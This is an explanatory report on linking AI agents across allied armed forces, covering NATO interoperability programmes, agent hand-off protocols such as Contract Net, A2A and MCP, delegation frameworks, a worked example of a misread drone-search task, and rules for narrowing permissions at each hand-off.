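# Connecting AI agents across allied armed forces: task hand-offs, shared secrets and the spread of failures

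## What allied forces are connecting, and why it is hard

Armed forces are beginning to use AI agents to watch sensors, track ships and aircraft, and draft options for commanders. Allied countries do not all buy the same agents. One country's agent may run on an American model and its neighbour's on a French one, and each works under its own government's rules on secrecy and the use of force. When the countries operate together, their staffs want the agents to exchange reports and tasks without an officer retyping them. Doing that draws on long military experience of getting different nations' equipment to work together, and on newer, mostly civilian research on linked agents.

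### Terms, and an example

An agent is an AI system that pursues an assigned goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. For example, an agent ordered to find out which ships in an area have stopped broadcasting their position would choose which databases and cameras to query, query them and write up the result. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent in this sense.

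An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which reads and writes ordinary text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so companies and governments guard them closely. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels that are easily confused: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, its tools and the control loop around them), and the deployed system of agents and human operators. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. Heterogeneous agents differ in developer, underlying model, training, rules or owner, and the agents of two allied countries may well differ in all five.

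Countries may connect their forces as members of an alliance or of a coalition. An alliance is a standing arrangement. NATO's 32 members have promised, under Article 5 of their founding treaty, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and in peacetime they maintain common headquarters, technical standards and rules for handling secrets. A coalition forms for a particular operation and may include countries that have none of this in place with one another, so its members may have weeks to agree on arrangements that an alliance has developed over decades. The distinction is less clear in practice, because NATO works with many partners outside the treaty and its own members behave rather like a coalition where data are concerned. International Business Times UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* lists their "national systems, national rules and national sensitivities".

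In an invented example, three nations share the job of watching a busy strait. Nation A's agent directs a few drones and searches their video for anything unusual. Nation B's agent tracks ships, using coastal radar and the position signals that merchant vessels broadcast. Nation C's orchestrator requests reports from both, combines them into one picture and presents it to a multinational staff, whose officers decide whether to send a patrol boat. The agents come from three companies and run on three models, and no government holds the weights of another's model. Richard and colleagues illustrate their study with two similar scenarios, neither of which describes a system in service. One involves a shared picture for a group of warships, and the other a coalition orchestrator that takes in the outputs of national systems.

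### How allied systems exchange data today

NATO calls the general aim interoperability, which it defines as the ability to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently to achieve Allied objectives. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is Interoperability?* divides this into a technical part (systems can exchange data in real time), a procedural part (forces follow compatible tactics and procedures) and a human part (people share an operational language, trust each other and train together). In its example, a Norwegian radar, a German air-defence unit and a Dutch command post are of little use to one another until all three parts are in place.

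The technical side of connecting allied forces has long relied on message formats agreed in advance. The standard example is Link 16, the radio network over which NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries exchange tactical data. According to *Link-16 Data Exchange*, a US naval training text, the network sends data in 70-bit words, and a message normally takes one, two or three words. Three words come to 210 bits, about the space of 26 typed characters on an ordinary computer. Tactical information travels in fixed-format messages known as the J-series. Free-text messages carry voice, and users can also define a variable format, though the US Navy does not use it. Every receiver knows in advance what each part of a fixed-format message means, but the format leaves very little room for other information.

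These messages also carry processed results rather than raw radar data. A radar produces plots, which are single echoes. Before a frigate or a Patriot battery can share anything over Link 16, it has to turn its plots into tracks, which are confirmed targets such as aircraft or vehicles. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, attributes this design to the computers of the time, which raw data would have overwhelmed. Under this design, each system discards as clutter any echo it cannot identify with confidence. Two faint echoes from two nations' radars might together reveal a target that neither radar can find alone, such as a small wooden boat moving at night in the strait, but the systems never combine those echoes over Link 16.

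Systems that use the same agreed formats may still fail to work together, so NATO tests them every year at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Engineers and operators connect their national systems, look for faults, fix them and try again. The 2026 exercise ran from 8 to 26 June and was the largest so far. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the command that leads it, counted more than 30,000 tests and more than 4,000 participants from 46 nations, at least 14 of which are outside the alliance. NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) reports that over 600 capabilities were tested. Neither body gives a failure rate. Allied Command Transformation reports only that some capabilities worked as intended while others had problems that appeared once systems from dozens of nations were connected. It also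 says that successful transmission is not enough, because the receiving nation has to be able to understand the information, trust it and act on it.

### What agents change

For the systems CWIX has traditionally tested, engineers can write down the messages that may pass between two machines before anyone connects them. But much of what agents send each other is natural language composed at run time. Richard and colleagues list this among seven properties that set agents apart from earlier software: an orchestrator delegates through unstructured outputs such as plain sentences, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Nation B's agent might report that a contact is probably the tanker that anchored there yesterday, that it stopped broadcasting its position at 03:40, and that the identification rests partly on a partner's photograph. No J-series track message has room for that. The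 report is more useful than a track because it expresses doubt and gives a reason, but it is harder to check because "probably" has no agreed value and Nation C's orchestrator may drop the word when it summarises.

Other properties on the list also matter for connection. An agent can select its own sources, so the set of systems it draws on may grow after the test. An agent with lasting memory changes with use, so one that passed in June may behave differently in October even though nobody has updated it. Small variations also build up along a chain of steps, because each step starts from the result of the one before, so two runs from the same starting point can produce very different results. These points are all reasoned from what agents are. Richard and colleagues compared these properties with 240 testing practices from 26 mostly official documents, and they state that they ran no experiments.

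The little experimental evidence on variation in model output is civilian. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how the computer grouped requests for processing, and all 1,000 matched once the researchers corrected for that. *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, infers that two allies could run the same agent under the same rules on the same information and still see it take different actions, for instance because one computer was busy and missed a deadline. The article presents this as a risk to test for and cites no case of it in an exercise. If identical agents can differ in this way, a group of different agents is unlikely to be more predictable.

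The same flexibility is why armed forces want agents and language models in this role. A model that can read one system's output and write another's input might connect equipment whose makers never agreed on a format. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told journalists in Brussels on 25 November 2026 that AI now lets different weapon systems communicate, though it does not make common standards wholly obsolete. Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre* reports that he called this extraordinary news for NATO. His qualification about standards matters because a computer can reject a message that breaks a fixed format, and an operator can see the fault, whereas a model that mistranslates a report may produce a correctly formatted message that names the wrong ship.

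### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Official announcements tend to mix systems in daily use with experiments and plans. "AI" in these announcements also refers to several things, of which agents are only one.

The Maven Smart System, now in use, is a software platform that gathers sensor data and intelligence on one screen. It is based on technology from the American company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how image-recognition models mark possible targets in live satellite or drone video. A user can then pick a target, compare the weapons available nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same interface. In testimony to a congressional committee in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and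 a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury. This official's figure does not show how many errors occurred.

NATO's own version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security accreditation board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the platform connects command systems across NATO and can work with any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. It is the closest thing allied forces have fielded to the arrangement in the strait. But NATO's headquarters share one platform, under one accreditation, that can run different models, while the three agents in the strait have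 separate owners and nobody has accredited them as a combined system.

The Eastern Flank data network, a US-led effort to link sensors, weapons and command posts along NATO's border with Russia and Belarus, is partly in use and partly under construction. It is meant to let each member connect once to a common open-source architecture instead of building a separate connection to every other country. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported in June that six other nations had joined the United States on it. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*, which summarises an article in Breaking Defense, adds that each country keeps ownership and control of the data it provides. It also describes a four-day experiment in Romania, in which US and allied personnel combined data from three radars by different manufacturers into a single air picture without modifying any of the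 radars. This partly addresses the weakness of Link 16, but the air picture was a national one. Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*, reported in May that NATO intended to pass targeting data between at least two member states over the network by the end of the year.

The largest trials of the autumn took place in Latvia. For two weeks in October, Allied Command Transformation ran three linked sets of experiments at the Ādaži and Sēlija training areas, on communications and data networks, targeting, and defence against drones. Cazalet (2026), who attended the closing event, NATO FUSE, reports in *Destroying 9 million drones a year* that the exhibits included the use of AI to make different command systems interoperable. More than 30 countries and over 100 companies took part, according to a NATO general quoted by International Business Times UK. One stated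 aim of the targeting work is to cut the time between information and decision by more than half, with humans keeping authority over any use of weapons. NATO described the trials as experiments, not purchases, and had yet to assess the findings when they ended. The Brussels Times' *NATO eyes rapid tech integration as testing in Latvia targets drone threats* nevertheless reports that the chair of NATO's Military Committee told visitors he expected units on the eastern flank to have a sensor-to-weapon chain in 2027 that works across several nations' systems against drone swarms. In a parallel European Union effort, a project under the French company Thales moved forward after a live test, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported on 3 December in *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*. These trials connected sensors, command systems and AI tools that sift data and suggest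 options. It is hard to tell from outside how far any of those tools were agents in the strict sense.

The programme that most clearly involves agents, the US Department of War's "Agent Network", is also the least advanced. It was launched in June 2026. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets on their own. The department promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so much of the work evidently lies ahead. The release names three US regional commands as partners and no allied nation.

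The political commitment is one sentence, which NATO's leaders declared in Ankara on 8 July 2026: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." Here "interoperable" describes only the cloud, not the models that allies are adopting. A government could therefore keep the promise to the letter with a model that no ally's system can connect to. ECFR reads the declaration more broadly, as a pledge to make drones, cloud and AI models all interoperable, and asks how far Europe would then depend on American software.

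### Trust, secrecy and the spread of failure

Allied forces have so far fielded shared platforms and tested links between sensors and command systems. According to the public record, agents from different nations mostly do not yet pass work to one another. The difficulties of doing so are already clear enough to describe, and the strait case illustrates them.

Trust is the problem of how far to rely on an agent that somebody else built. The officers on the multinational staff did not train Nation A's agent and have never seen its test results. They need to know how often it mistakes a fishing boat for a minelayer, whether it makes more mistakes in fog, and whether "probably" in its reports means a 60% chance or a 90% chance.

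Secrecy may keep them from finding out. Nation A has good reason to withhold its model's weights, where its drones are and how sharp its cameras are, all of which an enemy would want to know. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* finds the same habit in allied intelligence generally. It says NATO has capable sensors in every domain, but the data stay scattered across national systems and nations share them selectively. Vandier made a similar point at his November briefing. According to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, he said that the technology already exists but NATO lacks the ability to share classified data on a large scale.

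Errors can spread because each agent works from what the others produce. Suppose Nation A's agent wrongly labels a fishing boat as a minelayer. Nation B's agent reads the report and attaches the label to its own radar track. Nation C's orchestrator now holds two reports of a minelayer in the same place, both based on the same mistake. An intruder who takes over one agent could use the same route to reach the other two.

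These problems make one another worse. Nation A keeps its model secret, so Nation C can test the agent only by sending it questions and may never find the conditions in which it confuses the two kinds of boat. Nation B has promised to protect Nation A's drones, so it removes from its report any mention of where the label came from. The orchestrator therefore treats one mistake as two independent sightings, and the staff grow more confident when they should be checking. Each government has acted sensibly by its own standards, and the only component that malfunctioned is the one that misread a fishing boat. Delegation between agents also shortens the time between a failure and its arrival in the commander's picture, as Richard and colleagues point out, so the officers in the strait have less time to ask Nation B how it knows.

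## Handing a task from one nation's agent to another's

Suppose Nation B's agent has just reported the silent contact in the strait, which is probably yesterday's tanker. Nation C's orchestrator has no camera, so it needs one of Nation A's drones to take a look. The two agents need an agreed way to arrange this, whereas two officers could do it over the radio in half a minute because they have trained together and can ask each other what they mean.

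A hand-off is the transfer of a task, with its context and limits. C's orchestrator has to find an agent that can do the job, describe the job and get the agent to accept it. It tells A's agent what it needs to know and what it must not do, follows its progress and checks that the result answers the question. Computer scientists have worked on these steps since about 1980, and most of what they have learned comes from simulations and civilian software.

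### Contract Net and the coalition experiments

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes the classic scheme, which was developed at a Canadian defence research establishment, and illustrates it with a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A computer with work to give out acts as the manager and broadcasts a task announcement. Computers that could do the work reply with bids, and the manager awards the task to one or more bidders, which become contractors. These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

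Each announcement has four slots: who may bid, a short description of the work, what a bid must contain, and the deadline for bids. In Smith's example, computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors. It announces that bidders must have a sensor and be in Area A, and that each bid must give the bidder's position and list its sensors. Computer 42 offers three sensors and wins a contract for two of them. The manager and the sensor sites choose each other on different grounds. The manager selects for a mix of sensor types spread across the area, while each sensor site looks for the nearest manager because distance makes communication harder. Allied nations likewise have their own reasons for taking or declining a job.

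Smith tested the protocol only in simulation. It specifies what kind of information goes into each slot, but the user still has what he called the "difficult task" of deciding the content for a given subject. All the simulated computers used one simple language, to which the user added terms such as "sensor" as needed. A common language was easy to arrange because the machines had a single designer, which three governments buying from three companies do not have.

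About twenty years later, the Coalition Agents Experiment (CoAX) took up the multinational version of the problem. It was an international research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Three of its researchers, Allsopp, Beautement and Kirton (2001), described coalition staffs whose command systems used incompatible data formats and gave commanders only "scattered snapshots of the battlespace". CoAX staged demonstrations in 2000, 2001 and 2002, all set in a conflict over a fictional country called Binni. The plan for the 2002 demonstration (CoAX, 2002) lists 15 participating organisations, including Australia's defence science organisation, the British company QinetiQ and the US Naval Research Laboratory. According to *Dynamic Agent Systems in the CoAX Binni 2002 Experiment* (Wark, Zschorn and colleagues, 2003), the goal of that demonstration was to show that agents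 could make command and control agile and flexible.

CoAX's *Coalition Starter Pack*, a web page for countries that join the coalition late, tells the newcomer to install a common layer of software, the CoABS Grid, and then to put a "wrapper" around each of its own agents, which is code that gives the agent an interface to the others. A country could therefore keep the agents it already had, but someone had to write each wrapper and decide what the agent's own terms corresponded to on the other side. A demonstration can show that such a connection works, but it provides little evidence of how often the connection would fail with agents that nobody had prepared for it.

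### The current protocols

Today's nearest equivalent of Contract Net is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which now belongs to an open-source foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and lists uses in phones, finance and supply chains, but no military ones. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, uses A2A to hand long-running jobs to agents inside other companies' apps.

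Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file in which an agent's owner states what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with a number, a history and a current state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The designers assumed that the requester cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This suits allies, because Nation A can take a job from Nation C without revealing how its agent works, but it also means that C cannot see how A's agent has interpreted the request.

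The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how an agent uses a tool or a source of data. In the strait, C's request would travel to A's agent over A2A, and A's agent might then use MCP to query its own video archive. The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version and details of the sender, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that lacks information can reply that it needs input, and the requesting program then repeats the call with the answer attached. Long jobs go through an extension called Tasks.

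These protocols standardize a good deal of what CoAX's participants had to build themselves. Two agents that follow A2A can find each other's cards, agree on a version and tell a failed task from a finished one. But a request that does not state its A2A version counts as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 will reject it with an error. Allies who update their software on different schedules would need to support both versions for a while.

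Neither protocol ensures that both agents understand a term in the same way. A2A will deliver the word "vessel" intact, but it doesn't define whether a rowing boat counts as one. Smith left this gap to his users in 1980, and it remains. A language model that misreads a request will seldom stop with an error.

### A framework for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, discusses what a hand-off should contain beyond delivery of the message. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, which also transfers authority and responsibility, sets roles and limits, makes the intent clear and gives the parties grounds to trust each other. By this definition, splitting a job into pieces and sending them out is only part of delegating it.

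They list eleven characteristics of a task that determine how closely to supervise it, including how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo the effects, how easily someone can check the result and how much background the work requires. Searching a sector with a drone's camera needs less supervision, since the drone can fly again and an officer can look at the pictures. An order for a fishing boat to stop needs closer supervision because nobody can take it back once the crew has reacted.

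The framework's central rule is "contract-first decomposition". An agent should hand over a task only if there is a precise way to check the outcome. Otherwise, it should keep splitting the task until every piece can be checked that way. "Find out what the tanker is doing" has no clear test, but it can be split into the questions of whether the ship is moving, whether another vessel is alongside and whether the name on the hull matches the register. An officer can check each answer against an image or a record.

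Some military questions do not split this way. Even after someone has answered all the factual parts, deciding whether a ship is behaving suspiciously takes judgement. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by letting a human expert or a panel decide whether a result is good enough, but the speed of the hand-off then depends on how quickly they decide. The framework is a design argument that draws on management research and computer security, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with it. They also have in mind an open market where millions of agents trade with strangers. An alliance has far fewer agents and knows who owns each one, so parts of the design, such as deposits that an agent forfeits for bad work, are of little use in the strait.

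### Finding an agent and describing the task

C's orchestrator can look for a suitable agent in a central register or ask all the agents it can reach. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registers will scale and prefer a market in which agents bid for advertised tasks. Scale matters little with a few dozen agents, and a register kept by the joint staff has the advantage that a person has decided which agents are on it. But a register goes out of date. It may list A's drones as available when two are refuelling and wind has grounded the third. Bidding avoids this problem because each answer is current. Smith also let the manager demand an immediate reply, so that a computer unable to bid could report whether it was busy, ineligible or giving the task a low priority. C should wait in the first case and look elsewhere in the second. C can combine the two methods by sending its announcement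 only to agents on the register.

Either way, C relies on what owners declare about their agents. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, state the usual matching rule mathematically. For each capability a task requires, a group must have at least as many agents with that capability as the task needs. The rule works as long as the labels are reliable. Two agents may both declare "ship identification" when one reads names off hulls and the other guesses a ship's type from its outline, and the rule will treat them as interchangeable. Ghumare remarks that the examples on an agent card are closer to product copy than to documentation. Testing is needed to find out whether a card is accurate.

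The next choice is between fixed fields and ordinary language. Software can check fields before anything takes off and reject a search area that lies on land or a deadline that has already passed. Fields also mean the same to an agent trained mostly on French as to one trained mostly on English. But somebody has to foresee what people will want to ask. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Collaboration Gap* that nobody can define a format in advance for every situation, or force independent owners to use it. The first point applies to alliances as much as to anyone else. For example, the designer of a form for sector searches would not have thought to include a field for reporting that a crew appear to be waving. The second point is weaker for an alliance, which can make a format a condition of connecting.

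A2A allows structured data and free text in the same message, so a task message can put the area, the times and the limits in fields and explain the reasons for the request in a sentence or two. It is harder to decide which items are too important to leave in free text.

### Acceptance, context and limits

Tasks may all pass through C's orchestrator, or the agents may deal with each other directly. Central control lets the staff see who is doing what, and cancel it, from one place. It also creates a single point of failure, and an orchestrator that handles every request can become a bottleneck, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. With direct exchange, B's agent could ask A's for a photograph at once and would still get it if C's system were down. Smith made the same argument for Contract Net, in which no single failure can stop all negotiation. However, the staff may then never learn that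 B's report depends on A's photograph. Sending C a copy of each direct request would preserve the record but add a little traffic.

A's agent must also be able to refuse a task. Ordinary bids in Smith's simulation were binding, which reduced the number of messages but meant that one computer could win more work than it could handle and leave tasks waiting in a queue. When the manager had already chosen a computer, Smith let it skip the bidding and award the task directly, and the recipient could then refuse and give its reason. A2A has a "rejected" state for refusals and an "input required" state, which, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, means that the agent needs more input from the user to continue. A2A has no structured way for two agents to negotiate the scope of a task before one of them commits, a gap that Tomašev and colleagues noted shortly before version 1.0 appeared.

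Having a way to refuse is of little use if the agent never takes it, and language models tend to go along with requests. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A current model's zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and to stop and query it. But people who receive queries all day start to approve them by reflex. With half an hour to find a ship, A's agent should probably ask only when two readings of the request would send the drone to different places or make it collect different evidence.

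It is hard to decide how much background to send with a task. If A's agent is told that B suspects the tanker is yesterday's, it can fetch yesterday's photograph and compare. It can also detect a request that makes no sense, for instance because the tanker is already on another of its cameras. The usual argument for sending less is secrecy, and rules on classified information may leave no choice. Tomašev and colleagues add that tasks needing little context can go to less trusted agents. Sending less can also reduce bias, because an agent told to expect a tanker may be more likely to report one, and its report will then look like independent support for B's guess.

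A's agent does need all the limits on the task, including where the drone may fly, how low, until when, and whether the agent may pass part of the work to somebody else. If it may, C needs a way to cancel the whole task, along with any part passed on. Smith's termination message ended a contract and all its outstanding subcontracts. The task message can record whether C had the right to give the order and what credentials would prove it, but it cannot settle these questions of authority.

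### Progress, results and completion

A2A offers three ways to follow a task. C's orchestrator can ask for the current state at intervals, hold a connection open to receive updates as they occur, or give A's agent an address to send updates to. Asking at intervals is the slowest, but Ghumare notes that it works from behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections, and many military networks have such firewalls. By default, an A2A request does not return until the task has ended or stalled. That is fine for a five-second answer, but during a twenty-minute search C's orchestrator would receive nothing and might treat the link as dead.

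C must also decide whether to track only the outcome or also the intermediate steps and the methods A's agent uses. Close tracking catches a failing search in time to fix it, but it takes more resources and reveals more of what A wants to keep private. A few agreed milestones, such as arrival in the sector and first sighting, give C most of the benefit. If the drone turns back early, C can then give the task to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task can bounce back and forth between two barely suitable agents, and suggest a waiting period before anyone reassigns it again.

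The result should include what the agent did not manage to do. "Nothing found" means something different when the agent searched the whole sector in clear weather than when cloud hid a third of it. A form with space only for sightings will not record that difference.

The current protocols are weakest at checking that a task has been completed. In A2A, "completed" means that the task finished successfully, and the agent that did the work reports this itself. Tomašev and colleagues objected in February 2026 that the requester then accepts the result without further verification, and that the protocol had no standard place to attach proof. Version 1.0 added signed agent cards a month later. A signature helps C establish whose agent it is dealing with, but does not show that the agent did the job properly. Ghumare's detailed account of the new version describes nothing that would show this.

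Their remedy is to add a field to the task, called a verification policy, that states what evidence the result must include, who or what will check it, and whether the evidence needs a signature. An agent that cannot supply the evidence must decline the task before starting. The check may be a direct look at the result, an audit by a trusted third party, a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, or agreement among several agents. For a sector search, a direct look is the obvious choice. A mathematical proof could show only that A's software processed a picture correctly, not that the drone had photographed the right ship.

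The timing of the check also matters because A2A accepts no further messages to a task once it has ended, so any correction must be sent as a new task. Unless C's orchestrator links the new task to the old one, the mistaken result may remain alongside its replacement.

### Agents that have never met

Researchers working on robots and game-playing programs posed this problem long before language models could talk to each other. Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken wrote about "impromptu teams" in 2005, and in 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues named the problem ad hoc teamwork. The aim is to build an agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar teammates when they have had no chance to agree on a method. A common test was a pursuit game in which several agents had to trap a moving target. A newcomer had to work out from its teammates' moves which side each would cover, and take the remaining side.

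Agents built on language models can ask questions instead of guessing. Davidson and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and Microsoft Research, tested how much that helps. They gave pairs of agents a maze on a six-by-six grid and hid about half the squares from each agent, so that only the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns of conversation, in any format they chose, to reach the goal. A separate model extracted the agreed route from each transcript, and a program compared it with the real maze.

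The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The study covered 32 models, most of which could solve all or part of such mazes alone, even with the information split over two maps. Nearly all did worse when working with a second copy of themselves. Scores dropped especially sharply for small models trained to imitate larger ones.

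Mixed pairs are closer to the situation in the strait. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, they scored 0.77 on average if o3 sent the first message and 0.62 if the weaker model did. The 95% margins of error were 0.04 and 0.06, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be because, in the transcripts, o3 opened by setting out a coordinate system, saying where the start was and asking for the squares it could not see. When the weaker model opened, o3 tended to copy its looser style and plan one move at a time. In one pairing across companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

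Davidson and colleagues then had o3 take part only at the beginning, after which a weaker model took over its side. A single opening message from o3 was enough to raise the weaker models' scores substantially. Bringing o3 in later to rescue a conversation helped less the longer the weak pair had been talking. For allied forces, this suggests that improving the first message would help more than keeping a stronger agent ready to sort out confusion. An agreed form might help as much as o3's opening message, but the study did not test one because it deliberately left the agents without a format.

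The scores are probably out of date, because the models are from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them. Within the study, larger models and those that reason at length tended to cooperate better. The task also differs from a search. In the maze, the two agents act as equals and talk throughout, whereas a hand-off may consist of one request and one reply, which leaves fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding.

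One failure from the transcripts applies almost unchanged to hand-offs between nations' agents. Two copies of the model Grok 3 exchanged coordinates, one giving the row first and the other the column. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way, so the agents seemed to agree. But any pair with two different numbers meant a different square to each agent.

### "Confirm the vessel"

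The same thing can happen with a verb. Here is the message that C's orchestrator might send to A's agent about the silent contact.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task number | C-118 |
| Sender and authority | Nation C's orchestrator, for the duty officer of the multinational staff |
| Task type | Search by drone video |
| Area | Sector 7, four corners in latitude and longitude |
| Time | Start by 04:15, answer by 04:45 (UTC) |
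| Object | Radar track B-62, with last position and course |
| Instruction | Search the sector and confirm the vessel |
| Context | Nation B reports: probably the tanker anchored here yesterday, no position signal since 03:40 |
| Limits | Stay above 1,500 metres, stay out of territorial waters, do not pass the task on |
| Progress | Report on arrival, at first sighting and if the search stops early |
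| Result | Position, time, one image, finding in one sentence, confidence from 0 to 1 |
| Completion test | (blank) |

A's agent accepts the task. At 04:31 the drone finds a large tanker at the position expected from the radar track. The agent returns the position, the time, an image, the sentence "Vessel confirmed" and a confidence of 0.95, and marks the task as completed. Every field has the right kind of content, so the reply would pass an automated format check.

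Radar tracks sometimes turn out to be waves or birds, so A's agent took "confirm" to mean checking that a ship was really there. It was 95% sure that one was, and it was right. But C's orchestrator had sent the request to find out whether the ship was yesterday's tanker, so it records that two nations have identified the tanker, with 95% confidence. Yesterday's tanker had passed an inspection, so the officers decide to leave this ship alone. The ship in the picture is actually a different one of about the same size. Richard and colleagues warn that individually valid outputs may conflict when a system combines them. Here the outputs appear to agree, so the officers have even less reason to look again.

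Filling in the blank completion test would have prevented this. It could have read: "Identity counts as confirmed only if the ship's name or IMO number is legible in the attached image. Otherwise return 'vessel present, identity not established'." (The IMO number is a seven-digit number that a large merchant ship keeps for life, even if its name changes.) A's agent could not then have met the request with a picture of an unidentified tanker, and an officer could have checked the answer in a few seconds by looking for the name or number.

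The test would have exposed a second problem before take-off. If the drone's camera cannot read lettering from 1,500 metres, the question cannot be answered within the limits. Nation A's agent should then reject the task or reply that it needs input, and the staff would still have more than half an hour to ask Nation A for permission to fly lower. With the field blank, nothing in the message links the limits to the question.

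Even if C had written "identify", an agent might reasonably have treated the ship as identified after establishing only that it was a tanker. The test works with either verb because it specifies the evidence required. It does not guard against a misread digit or a false name painted on the stern. Someone also has to write the test. Allies could agree on tests for their most common requests before an operation and try them out at an exercise such as CWIX. An unusual request would still arrive without a test, and A's agent would have to ask what C means.

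## Deciding who may give orders, and who can stop an agent

C's search request named the duty officer of the multinational staff as its authority. But any program can enter an officer's title, and even a genuine order from that officer may go beyond what Nation A lets others do with its drones. Coalitions have long-standing arrangements for settling such matters between people. Agents need those arrangements in a form that software can check, because an agent may act on a request before any officer has read it.

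### National command and caveats

A country that sends forces to a coalition keeps what NATO calls full command, which includes the power to withdraw them, and lends the coalition's commander narrower authority, such as the right to direct them in particular missions. One unit may then answer to different headquarters for different purposes. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the command arrangements for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The combined headquarters in Qatar had a four-star American officer and a three-star British national commander. An American-led centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence.

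Countries also attach national caveats, which are restrictions on what their forces may do within the coalition. In Afghanistan, several NATO governments kept their troops away from the south, where the fighting was heaviest. To apply its caveats, a country usually posts an officer to the coalition headquarters. The officer compares proposed tasks with national law and policy and can refuse them on the country's behalf. Officers call this playing the red card. A refusal covers only that country's forces, so the commander may give the job to somebody else.

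Some caveats are secret, and a government can change them overnight, so Nation C's orchestrator will never have a complete and current list of what Nation A's drones may do. It can drop requests that would obviously fail, but A's system has to make the final check, under rules that A's officers maintain. That system may have to refuse without giving a reason, in which case C cannot tell whether a smaller request would succeed.

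### Identity and credentials

A's system must first establish who is asking. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. If an officer does this, the log contains the officer's name whether the officer or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

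A credential is a digital statement of what its holder may do, for whom and until when. The issuer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a forgery or a later change. Many credentials in use today work for anyone who presents them. NIST recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It also points to a method that requires the holder to prove possession of a key, so a stolen credential is of little use on its own.

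*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how limits can get lost when an agent passes work on. An orchestrator summarises a user's task and gives part of the description to another agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm which program is calling, but not whether anybody authorised the action.

The usual remedy is a rule that permissions may only narrow at each hand-off. *DelegateGuard* (2026) states it formally. An agent that holds a parent grant P may issue a new grant N only if:

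- purpose(N) ⪯ purpose(P)
- labels(N) ⊆ labels(P)
- operations(N) ⊆ operations(P)
- sinks(N) ⊆ sinks(P)
- depth(N) < depth(P)

The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set is also in the second, and ⪯ means the new purpose is the same as the old one or a more specific part of it. Labels are the kinds of information the holder may use, sinks are the places it may send results, and depth is the number of further hand-offs it may make. In *DelegateGuard*'s example, an orchestrator working on a confidential contract may let a formatting agent send a summary to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent receives any work.

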